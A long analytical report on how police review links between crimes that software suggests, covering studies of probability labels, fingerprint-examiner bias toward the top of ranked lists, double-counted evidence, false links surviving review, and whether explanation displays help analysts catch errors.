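Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting an official scale. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, participants wrote down the lowest, highest and best figures they thought the authors had in mind. The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official American one. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range was 5–20%, scored 53%, because the ranges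 shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together.

| What the reader saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. About half of the people who could open the table or the pop-up never did, even though the researchers had told them about it. This is a problem for the College's guidance, which has analysts attach the yardstick to a report as an appendix. An officer glancing at a coloured bar is no more likely than those participants to look up a key.

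The experiment shows that participants who were shown the range took the intended meaning from the sentence, which is what a label is for. It does not show that they understood probability better, because they could copy the range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, cites a further experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges, with or without the words, also worked better than words alone.

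Another approach is to base the scale on how readers already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and their scale worked better than the official one used in international climate reports. They also found that intelligence analysts' understanding of the terms did not match their organisations' scales, so training in analysis had evidently not been enough to make everyone use the words alike.

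Likelihood labels are especially easy to misread when the probability is low, as it is for most suggested links. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people agreed least about "unlikely". In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words overestimated the risks more than people who also saw numbers, especially when the risks were small. Other readers underestimate low probabilities. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people often use "unlikely" for things that will not happen at all. An officer could therefore dismiss an "unlikely" link with a 29% chance of being true, which is too high to ignore when investigating a serious crime series.

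Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the reverse. An officer may therefore read "likely link" as advice to pursue the link.

Numbers also help when officers need to combine several links. Suppose three links join four burglaries into a series, and each link has a 70% chance of being true. If the links are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. On the yardstick, each link is "likely" but the complete series is "unlikely". An officer who sees only the words has no obvious way to work this out. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people calculated more accurately with exact figures than with words,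 partly because they did the sums instead of guessing. Ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" gave no such advantage.

Numbers are therefore better than labels, both for agreement about meaning and for calculation. But most participants in these studies were members of the public reading about foreign affairs or health, and detectives may read a label on a crime link differently. A number's accuracy also depends on how it was produced. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, notes that people's numerical estimates tend to be overconfident, so asking an officer to enter a percentage would not ensure that the estimate was calibrated.

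### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

A suggestion's place in the list can also influence a reviewer, even when the suggestion has no label. The best evidence on this comes from fingerprint examiners, who use systems known as AFIS to search a database for prints resembling a mark from a crime scene. These systems return a ranked list of candidates, as linking software does with crimes. Police rely on a similar safeguard here too. The saying "Latent examiners make idents, not AFIS" means that an examiner, not the software, decides whether prints match.

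Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking affected the examiners. They took 160 marks of medium or low quality and made lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each. They placed the true match first in some lists, and second or third, well down the list, or last in others. Most lists contained no true match, as in real casework. The 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court, received the lists as part of their ordinary work and did not know they were in a study. They had to judge every candidate, which made 55,200 comparisons in total, 1,832 of them with a true match.

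The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, by ruling them out or calling them inconclusive. The match's position in the list did not, on its own, make a statistically significant difference. They missed 26% when the match was first, 28% when it was second or third, 31% when it was well down the list and 26% when it was last.

Examiners spent longer on a true match when it came first than when the same print came lower. They missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, and in those quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match below first place. The researchers caution that they did not prove that haste caused the errors, since they only observed how long each examiner took.

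False identifications were rare (49 in the whole experiment), but they clustered in the first two places on the lists. Thirty-seven may have been misclicks, because the examiner had marked more than one print in the same list as the match. The other 12 also clustered near the top.

It is less certain that position caused these errors. The software had ranked the wrong candidates by similarity, so those at the top also looked most like the mark. Dror and Wertheim answer that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down the same list. This supports their view, but a close lookalike could fool an examiner wherever the true match was. There were also very few such cases, with only four in the 20-candidate lists and none of those left after the researchers excluded possible slips.

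In two further experiments, the researchers changed the scores beside the prints, for example by spreading them further apart. This did not significantly change how many true matches the examiners missed. In the last experiment, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores, but the researchers concluded that rank mattered more than score.

A candidate's rank in the software's list may influence crime analysts more than fingerprint examiners. An examiner can compare ridges in two images, but an analyst often has only two short reports of ordinary burglaries, and so has less evidence to weigh against the software's ranking. The examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study also had to judge every candidate, whereas a New York analyst can stop whenever a plausible link turns up. The study did not test crime linking, however.

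A larger database also produces more misleading resemblances. In the investigation of the Madrid train bombings, examiners wrongly identified a man whose print was remarkably similar to the mark. The system found his print because it could search tens of millions. Linking software has the same problem. If the invented database grew from 10,000 crimes to 20,000, the first program would flag about 200 unrelated crimes instead of 100. A close resemblance is therefore weaker evidence when it is the best match in a whole city's files than when it is the best in one precinct's, and a reviewer should require more evidence before accepting it.

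### Better numbers, error rates and shuffled lists

The obvious fix is to calibrate the scores and print the number beside the word. The order may matter, because research described in the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that readers gave most weight to whichever came first. So "4% (remote chance)" is probably safer than "remote chance (4%)". Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its reports between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because they feared the figures would look scientifically measured, but they came to accept the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements of probability.

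Developers can calibrate scores only on solved cases, which may be the easier ones. They would also need to repeat the calibration for each type of crime and each database, because a probability that is accurate for robbery in one city may be quite wrong for burglary in another.

A second grade could show how much evidence the number is based on. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. Two links could both score 60%, one based on full reports and the other on reports with half the details missing. Judd and colleagues had no record of the suspect's gender in 37.5% of their cases and used a statistical method to fill the gaps. A reviewer would want to know if a score depended on details that no victim had reported.

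With each label, a force could also state how many past links with that label had turned out to be false and how many true links the software usually missed. "Of 100 past links with this label, 4 were true" would be hard to mistake for a recommendation to arrest. The experiments on probability words suggest that officers would understand such a figure more consistently than "likely", but they do not show that officers would reject more false links.

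Shuffling the list would keep examiners from taking a cue from a candidate's rank, but the evidence for doing so is poor. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers shuffled the candidates, and in the third, shuffling made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that it is "far from clear" that random order is warranted, because a good ranking also helps examiners use their time well.

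Shuffling a whole database of crimes would make even less sense, because the ranking makes the search possible. A force could instead shuffle only the first ten or twenty suggestions and hide their scores until the analyst had read each report and recorded a judgement. That would keep most of the benefit of the search and make the analyst's first opinion more independent, but it would need testing with real analysts before a force relied on it.

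## What can validating a suggested link establish?

An analyst who validates a suggested link may have checked that the records are correct, judged that the two offences look alike, or found separate evidence that one person committed both. Police forces and software makers call all three "validation", but only separate evidence tests whether the link is true.

### Checking records, comparing offences and finding evidence

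In the invented pair of burglaries, the analyst can open both reports and confirm that each mentions a lifted window pane and that the dates and addresses are right. This catches mistakes in the data, such as a wrong method of entry, and can also reveal gaps. In research data from the British database of violent and sexual offences, a 1 means police recorded a behaviour, but *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (2025) explains that a 0 can mean either that the offender did not do it or that nobody wrote it down. An analyst who reads the full report may be able to tell which, but correct records show only that the software compared the right facts.

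The analyst can also judge whether the burglaries look alike. This takes skill, and the analyst may notice something the software did not use, such as that the pane was left leaning neatly against the fence both times. But different people can commit very similar burglaries. For example, two burglars might have learned to lift out panes from the same friend.

Independent evidence is evidence about who committed each crime that does not rely on the crimes' similarity. It could be DNA, video, a confession, or property from both houses found in one garage. Such evidence can expose a false link that re-examining the panes cannot. If different people committed the two burglaries, both reports would still describe a lifted pane, but DNA that the burglars left in the two kitchens would not match.

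Police mostly use crime linking when they lack such evidence, so they can't expect to confirm every link this way. But they can use a suggested link to decide where to look. The University of Iowa's *UI researcher uses analytics to help police*, an article about a program called Series Finder, mentions that detectives can check security footage from nearby businesses to see if the same people appear at separate crimes. If the footage shows nothing useful, the link is still unproven, and an analyst's approval should not be treated as proof.

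Evidence also stops being independent of the link if the link influences the person who interprets that evidence. A detective who believes that one man committed both burglaries might reveal details of the second while questioning him, and the man might repeat them in a false confession. The same belief could affect whom an officer recognises in blurred footage. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 148 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three others, all belonging to presumably innocent people. They randomly attached a short biography to each of the three faces. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also describe an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17%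 of their own past judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The lifted pane has already contributed a factor of 25 to the invented pair's similarity score, which in Porter's Baltimore County data gave odds of 0.76 to 1 that the same person committed both burglaries. An analyst who confirms that the panes match and treats this as new evidence is in effect multiplying by 25 again:

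0.76 × 25 = 19, or odds of 19 to 1

The probability appears to have risen from 43% to 95%, but the analyst has learned nothing new about who committed the burglaries.

Matching shoe prints could justify the increase. If the same burglar would always leave the same print, and 1 in 25 other burglars would leave one like it, the print has a factor of 1 ÷ 0.04, also 25. The software has not used the shoe print, so the analyst can multiply by this factor if the choice of shoes is unrelated to the other clues.

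The analyst's comparison usually falls between these cases, because it combines facts the software used with details it missed. The analyst and the software may rely on many of the same facts. Chohlas-Wood and Levine chose Patternizr's features after asking experienced New York investigators which details had led them to connect crimes. That was a sensible way to build a search tool, but the reviewer is therefore likely to look for the same resemblances that put a crime on the list.

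The British tool that Woodhams and colleagues studied lets analysts compare recorded behaviours in a grid, which the researchers describe as independent of the AI predictions. Because the grid doesn't use the model's calculations, it can help an analyst find a mistake in them. But the model's score is also based partly on similar behaviour, so a match in the grid is not independent evidence that the same offender committed the crimes.

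The score may also change how similar two things look. In another part of their experiment, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned three faces "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.2 for similarity to the robber, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. The scores did not affect which face they picked, so a reviewer might see more resemblance than there is and still make the same decision. A force should still be wary of treating an analyst's impression of similarity as separate support for a high score.

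### How many false links remain after review

In the invented database of 10,000 crimes, the software flagged 4 true links and about 100 false ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of the true links and 20% of the false ones. On average, the reviewer then accepts 3.6 true links and about 20 false ones, so about 15% of the accepted links are true.

This reviewer's work is useful because it raises the share of true links from less than 4% to about 15%. Most accepted links are still false because the reviewer started with so many false ones. For at least half of the accepted links to be true, the reviewer could accept no more than 3.6% of the false links.

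The result is worse if the same features mislead both the reviewer and the software. The software picked the 100 false links out of 9,995 unrelated crimes because they resemble the index offence. If the reviewer read all 9,995 and wrongly accepted 20%, they would accept 1,999 crimes. Those would include about 20 of the 100 flagged crimes if the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the software's. They could include most of the 100 if the reviewer and the software both relied on distance and method of entry.

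| False links the reviewer accepts | True links accepted | False links accepted | Accepted links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 60 | 6% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 90 | 4% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer has rejected about ten links, but the accepted links are no more likely to be true than they were before the review. A test on randomly chosen pairs of crimes would not reveal this problem, because the reviewer might do well on ordinary pairs and badly on the similar-looking pairs that the software selects.

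A second reviewer helps only if their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. With the same 90% and 20% rates and unrelated mistakes, the second reviewer would leave about 3.2 true links and 4 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining links would be true. But a colleague who reads the same two reports and looks for the same resemblance might approve everything the first reviewer accepted, which would leave the share of true links at 15%.

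A force could measure these rates by adding solved crimes to the list. Stewart and Kukucka suggest something similar for face searches, which would include people known to be innocent, such as someone who had died before the crime. For crime linking, the force could take index offences from solved series and mix their true links with high-scoring crimes that other people are known to have committed, without telling the analysts which were which. The false links should have high scores because easy ones would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

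### Links that no one reviews

One of the offender's five past crimes is among the 9,896 that the software did not flag, so a perfect reviewer would find only four. The reviewer who accepts 90% of true links finds 3.6 on average, or 72% of the series.

If the reviewer spot-checked 500 unflagged crimes at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding the fifth. An analyst who remembers the case might find it more easily, which is one reason for a force to keep doing some searches that do not start from the software's list. The force could ask analysts to search for crimes linked to a sample of index offences without the software, then compare their results with the software's. It could also hide crimes from solved series and see whether the software finds them, as Porter did.

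### When accepted links become training data

Many models, including Patternizr, learn what a crime series looks like from people's earlier decisions. Series Finder learned from 51 patterns that police analysts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had identified among 4,855 break-ins. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2013) call these the "true patterns" in *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime*, and set the program's weights to reproduce them as closely as possible. If analysts had mostly noticed series within one neighbourhood, the program would learn that distance rules out a link. It would then rank distant crimes low, reviewers would rarely see them, and the next set of training patterns would again include few series that cross neighbourhoods.

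Series Finder can also make a mistake worse while building a single series. It starts from a few crimes, adds the most similar one, then recalculates which features define the series. If the series begins with two burglaries that share a lifted pane, and the program adds an unrelated burglary because it happened at the same time of day, it can give time of day more weight when choosing the next crime.

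In a blind test, however, the Cambridge program found nine crimes that belonged in known patterns and excluded eight that analysts had wrongly included, according to *A Statistical Learning Theory Framework for Supervised Pattern Discovery* (2013). The analysts later agreed that the eight did not belong. This suggests that a model can learn from people's general habits and still correct some of their individual mistakes. But the analysts' agreement was a judgement about how alike the crimes were, and it could also have been wrong.

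Training on convictions avoids some of this problem. The British data in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* include 1,482 offences in 493 series, all by offenders convicted of more than one offence. A conviction usually needs more support than an analyst's opinion. But a false link may have contributed to a conviction, and the data leave out offenders whom the police never caught.

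The greatest risk comes from adding newly accepted links to the training data. In the example, about 20 of the 24 accepted links are false, so the new training examples would include about five false links for every true one. Testing the model against other accepted links might not reveal this problem, since it would score well by predicting what reviewers accept. The force could reduce the risk by recording why it accepted each link and training only on those with independent evidence, though this would leave fewer and probably easier examples.

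### What investigators want from validation

Investigators want to check the output of AI systems. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve investigators from three teams at a British law enforcement agency. They drew 827 separate requirements from their notes for a system to detect a type of crime that they had to keep confidential. The system may not have been for crime linking, but the investigators would similarly have had to accept or correct its output.

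They wanted a person to assess the results, and one wanted to be able to make decisions manually. Several wanted a summary of why the system had reached its result, with key points they could review. One preferred a system that indicated when its results were uncertain. Another would accept a slower system if it was more accurate, and defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person would. Some were willing to spend time explaining their corrections so that the system could learn from them.

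These requests are reasonable, but they don't specify what would show that an output was wrong. An investigator could read the summary, check the key points and find them all correct, and the link could still be false. The "manual assessment" requested in the published remarks could mean checking the records, searching for independent evidence, or both.

The investigators also described conditions that would make careful assessment difficult. One called the volume of cases "enormous". Another said the main problem was working at pace, and complained that an existing tool produced many false positives. Yet Nowack and colleagues trained several models for each type of prediction so that the system would not miss a crime, which probably gives investigators more false positives to reject. The researchers also expect retraining on investigators' feedback to improve the system and reduce bias.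 That depends on the feedback being correct, and investigators in a hurry may make mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the software's output might be less likely to adopt its mistakes. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third.

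Half of the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the witness statements.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
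| Own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Participants who judged before seeing the rating were much more accurate initially. But many abandoned their first judgement when they saw the wrong rating. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the machine's wrong answer, while 67 chose "medium", the option between guilt and innocence. A reviewer of crime links might similarly mark a false link as "possible" instead of rejecting it. If the police keep investigating "possible" links, they will investigate the false one despite the review.

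A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first. But once both groups could see the wrong ratings, only about 30% of each group got all three wrongly rated cases right.

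Some evidence suggests that judging first can also improve final decisions. In an experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's figure and then estimated again. In Agudo and colleagues' own first experiment, people who saw correct ratings before judging were more accurate, but this difference disappeared in the second. None of these experiments tested trained crime analysts, who may hold on to their own judgements more firmly.

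Agudo and colleagues propose that people should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. For crime linking, the analyst's first judgement would have to stay on record, and the software's score alone should not be enough reason to change it.

### Sequential unmasking and the time it takes

Forensic scientists have a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for reducing bias. *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, an entry in the forensic glossary of the American standards institute NIST, defines it as setting the best order for examining documents. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the idea to expert decisions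 in general, because the order in which people see the same information can change what they decide.

The FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because it had misidentified a fingerprint after the Madrid bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who starts from the suspect's print may find features in an unclear mark only because they are in the print. Similarly, an analyst who starts from a high-scoring crime may decide that the behaviours it shares with the index offence are the important ones.

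For crime linking, the analyst would first read the index offence and write down which behaviours seem distinctive. The software would then produce a short list without scores. The analyst would judge each crime, record how confident they were, and only then see the scores. They could change their mind, but would have to record the change and the reason.

The analyst would still know that the software had chosen every crime on the list. If the list also included solved crimes by other offenders, the analyst could no longer assume this, but someone else would have to prepare the list. In DNA testing, *Sequential Unmasking* gives a similar job to a case manager, who decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst. A team of four officers, like the one in Milan, might find it hard to spare someone for this.

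The reading also takes time. Woodhams and colleagues observed analysts, who typically spent 75 to 120 minutes on a list of 20 suggested links, or about four to six minutes per link. At that rate, reading the 104 flagged crimes in the example would take 6.5 to 10.5 hours for a single index offence. A force that investigates hundreds of burglaries a week could not do this for all of them.

New York's police department could probably have staff read the first ten results for each of the 400 or so complaints that its users ran through Patternizr each week. At the British analysts' pace, this would take roughly 250 to 400 hours a week, though burglary reports may be quicker to read than the sexual offences those analysts handled. Chohlas-Wood and Levine write that the department was spending hundreds of thousands of hours a year, or at least several thousand a week, searching for patterns by older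 methods. Hiding the scores from the readers would add only the time needed to write down each judgement and reconsider it afterwards. If that is too much, a force could reserve the procedure for links that would lead officers to question or arrest someone.

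## Do visible analytic steps help users find errors?

Visible analytic steps can help a reviewer find some errors, such as a wrong record or a link that depends on one doubtful clue, but they cannot show how often the software is wrong. Studies with police have mostly recorded what people thought of the displays, so it is less clear how many errors users find in practice. In experiments on other tasks, explanations have often made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

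### What each display can expose

Software can show the records it compared, the weight it gave each feature, how it grouped the crimes, the results other settings would have produced, and a log of the user's actions. Each could expose a different mistake.

| What the reviewer sees | Error it could expose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Input records | A wrong or missing entry | The database has a lifted pane, but the report describes a smashed one |
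| Features and weights | A clue that should not count | Two reports score as similar because the same officer wrote both in the same stock phrases |
| Grouping of crimes | A crime that does not fit | A group of midday burglaries includes one at 3 a.m. |
| Alternative results | An unstable group | Two burglaries separate after a small change in the weight given to distance |
| Log of the user's steps | A mistake by the analyst | The analyst searched only semi-detached houses and so hid a similar burglary of a bungalow |

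Anyone can compare a record with a report, but judging a weight requires knowing what it should be. Porter's model relied almost entirely on the distance and number of days between crimes. An analyst who cares about technique might see this as a flaw, but closeness in place and time may be the best clue for burglary. Stable results can also mislead, because if two burglars work the same streets in the same way, the software may link their crimes under every setting.

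None of these displays would reveal a high overall error rate. In the invented database of 10,000 crimes, about 100 of the 104 flagged crimes were falsely linked. A reviewer could open any of those 100 and find accurate records, sensible weights and a stable group, because the software flagged them for real similarities. The reviewer would need test results or a record of past outcomes to learn that about 96% of the links were false.

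The displays also don't show the offender's fifth crime, which the software failed to flag. Changing the settings might bring it up by chance, but the analyst would see no sign on the screen that a crime was missing.

### How the Concept Explorer shows its working

The EU-funded VALCRI project built analysis software from 2014 to 2018 with police partners in Britain and Belgium. One of its aims was "computational transparency", which VALCRI's *Project Periodic Report* (2018) defines as showing people, in a form they can understand, how a computation produced its recommendations. The project team worried that police systems could keep associating innocent people with criminal profiles, which could lead to repeated stops and searches.

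*Making Machine Intelligence Less Scary for Criminal Analysts* (Jentner, Sacha and colleagues, 2018) describes the Concept Explorer, VALCRI's tool for comparing crimes. The tool picks out terms such as "window" and "rear" from the written account of each crime. It also looks for terms that recur in the same order. "Window" alone could mean that the burglar entered or left that way, but "window, steal, door" probably means that he came in through the window and left by the door.

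The tool then draws each crime as a dot on a map, with similar crimes close together, and colours the dots by group. A table shows how often each feature occurs in each group, and the analyst can check it against the original reports. The analyst can also change the weight of any feature or switch to another method of drawing the map or forming the groups.

In one worked example, a user examining school burglaries gave more weight to "door", "window" and "rear", and the tool grouped the crimes by those features. When the user redrew the map with another method, small rings of identical crimes appeared, including some in which the burglar had climbed onto a roof. Filtering for these left 46 crimes, which an analyst who had seen only the first map could easily have overlooked.

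The tool also lets users check whether a group is stable. Early versions regrouped the dots after every change, and analysts lost track of what had happened. Now the dots move but keep their old colours until the analyst asks for new groups. If dots of one colour scatter after a small change, that group is unstable.

This flexibility also creates a risk. A user who gives more weight to "window" and then regroups the crimes will tend to get a group of window burglaries. Because the user's choice helped produce that group, it is weak evidence that window burglaries belong together. An analyst who already suspects a series could keep adjusting the weights until the expected crimes appear in one colour. A log would let a colleague see how many settings the analyst tried before getting that result.

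The Concept Explorer keeps such a log, but the analysts didn't find it particularly useful. Experts who saw a later version agreed it could help explain a decision, though they found it complex and wanted labels and the actual weights. The project's ethics and legal board considered it crucial for court cases, where analysts may have to justify their decisions.

A display can also leave out the most useful clue. The Concept Explorer shows only patterns found in at least 5% of the selected crimes. If 2% of burglaries involve a lifted pane, that feature would not appear in a citywide selection, even though its rarity makes it valuable for linking crimes. It could appear if the analyst narrowed the selection to the 46 roof burglaries, because only two or so of them would have to share it. But an analyst who had not already noticed the panes would have little reason to narrow the selection in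 the right way.

Analysts did find one serious fault while the researchers were developing the tool. They compared an early version's results with the crime reports and judged the results fairly random, so the researchers changed how the software analysed the text. This is evidence that users can catch errors when they can check output against the records. But because the fault was glaring, it does not show that they would notice one false link among many plausible ones.

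Showing users more did not always help. The second version displayed many alternative maps at once, which the researchers expected to reveal interesting patterns, but the maps "just added confusion". One user, asked to work with a later version alone, said "Your clustering scares me to death!" The developers then replaced technical names with plain ones and several settings with a single slider. These changes were sensible, but the researchers acknowledge a trade-off between guiding users and showing them the alternatives. A user who sees only one map may not think to check whether another method gives a different answer.

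### What VALCRI's evaluations measured

VALCRI's *Final Report Summary* states that the project evaluated its system with 214 officers from 50 agencies in 16 countries during its final nine months. The periodic report describes the result as "end user feedback". The project also held three formal evaluations with nine users each, and reports that their feedback improved from one to the next.

Jentner and colleagues got feedback on the Concept Explorer from a developer of police software and from German investigators with no training in the tool. The developer and investigators found the features relevant and the table easy to understand, and the researchers concluded that their design had made the computation less scary.

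Such feedback helps developers, because analysts will not use a tool that frightens them. But an analyst can like and understand a display and still accept a false link. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

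VALCRI could have tested for both by planting errors, such as a changed method of entry or an unrelated burglary added to a group, and counting how many the analysts found with and without the display. It would also have needed to count the true links they rejected.

Some of VALCRI's transparency features were also at an early stage. The project rated its components by technology readiness level, from 1 (basic research) to 9 (a proven system in use). It integrated more than 75 components at level 5 (roughly, a prototype tested in a realistic setting), including functions for recording and replaying an analyst's work. More advanced ways of tracing an analysis were at levels 2 to 3, and the techniques for computational transparency were at "lower technology readiness levels".

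When the VALCRI project ended, its topics for new research included making the results of black-box analyses "understandable and verifiable by users." The Metropolitan Police in London and a sheriff's department in Florida were then preparing trials with real data. The project had built some promising displays, but its reports do not show that these helped officers find errors.

### An experiment with retired police officers

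Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested how explanations affected trust and decisions. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers, partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part, and 180 members of the public. Participants chose where to send a patrol, which is forecasting, not crime linking.

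Each participant completed eight rounds, with three minutes for each. In each round, they read invented notes from a police diary and an intelligence unit, chose a hotspot on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw an explanation as text, a visual display or a hybrid of the two. The explanations gave a confidence score, the contribution of factors such as past crime and time of day, a similar past case, and some of the information the AI lacked.

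The AI was wrong in four of the eight rounds. This design lets readers compare the participants with two very simple strategies.

| Who or what made the choice | Correct choices out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI | 4 |
| Always following the notes | 5 |
| Retired officers, on average | 4 |
| Members of the public, on average | 3 |

Neither the officers nor the members of the public did better than they would have by accepting every AI suggestion without reading the explanation. The form of explanation did not significantly affect how well members of the public judged when to follow the AI, and the researchers found no major differences between the forms among the officers.

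Officers who saw the hybrid explanation reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers. This finding is tentative because the 12 officers were divided among four versions, and one or two trusting people could have produced the gap. The explanations also had no detectable effect on trust among the 180 members of the public, although people rated the visual and hybrid versions more useful than no explanation.

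The test itself also has a problem. Nobody can prove in real life that a hotspot was the right choice, so the researchers decided in advance which answers were correct. They varied how much location data the AI had for each area, but it was right half the time whether the data was good or poor, so a participant who sensibly trusted it more when it had better data would have gained nothing. The explanations may have contained too little information to reveal the errors. The experiment shows that detailed explanations of this kind can fail to improve decisions, but not that a better explanation would fail too.

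Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. Analysts with a long list of suggested links might do the same if the display is complicated.

### What police analysts in North Rhine-Westphalia wanted explained

In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues asked working analysts what they needed to know. SKALA, a team in a German state's criminal investigation office, predicts each week which residential areas have a higher risk of burglary. Analysts in regional police agencies evaluate the predictions and pass them on, and patrol officers eventually act on them. SKALA used no software to explain its predictions, so the researchers adapted a tool that answered questions about them.

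Four analysts from three police departments tried it in early 2025. The study did not include patrol officers, who might want different things explained, such as what to look for on the street.

The analysts liked getting information they had not had before, such as the number of crimes, and two said the tool improved their understanding of the model. The questions they found most relevant were about which features mattered. One wanted to know why the model had not marked a particular area, and two wanted to influence which criteria the tool displayed. They also expected to have questions the tool did not cover, and some wanted a way to send these directly to SKALA.

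The question about unmarked areas would be especially useful in crime linking. An analyst who remembered a similar burglary could ask why it ranked low, and might find that a date was wrong or that the model gave too much weight to distance. This could reveal some missed links, but only for crimes the analyst thought to ask about.

The analysts had more trouble with the statistics in the explanations, such as the concentration of offences within a certain distance and period. Some found these too "scientific". Some also struggled with explanations of what would have to change to alter the prediction. One analyst said an ideal explanation would be that an area is unimportant because its residents have little money, cannot afford watches and so do not get burgled.

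That explanation is easy to understand, but it could be false. The features the researchers selected for their tool mostly concerned the number and timing of recent offences nearby. A story about watches would make the prediction sound sensible without describing how the model reached it, and a reviewer who found the story convincing would have less reason to look for an error. Developers should use plainer language, but not invent a reason because it sounds more natural.

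The study also shows how an explanation can describe the wrong model. The researchers had no access to SKALA's model, so they trained a substitute to imitate its predictions. The substitute found only 25% of the risk areas in some regions and 51% in others, where 78% of the areas it marked were false alarms. Beer and colleagues considered this good enough for studying how analysts used the tool, and it probably was. A police force should not use such a substitute to check individual predictions, because the explanation might give reasons that played no part in SKALA's prediction.

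### The case for showing the steps

Even if visible steps do little to help the first reviewer, they can help someone challenge a link later. Suppose police question a man about the second of the invented burglaries because the software matched it to one he had committed. If the police have kept the features and weights, his lawyer could point out that the second report describes a smashed pane. Without those records, the lawyer might only be able to argue that software makes mistakes.

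A log also preserves evidence of errors that nobody noticed at the time. If a link proves false, a supervisor can see whether the record was wrong, the analyst had filtered out better candidates, or the model had given weight to an irrelevant phrase. The force could then look for other links with the same fault. This works only if the log is reliable. VALCRI built a first prototype of a logging system that stored its records on separate hardware so that the police organisation's system administrator could not alter them.

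These benefits are a good reason to keep the steps visible, but they may come only after police have questioned or arrested someone. They also depend on a lawyer or supervisor having access to the record and time to read it. A force that relies on analysts to stop false links beforehand needs evidence that seeing the steps improves the analysts' own decisions.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

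In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better use of AI advice when they can see the separate assessments behind it. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Within each group, some participants also received a written explanation.

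People who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more often, although agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions, which was reasonable because disagreement did not signal an error in this experiment. The study does not show whether people would have noticed a disagreement that did.

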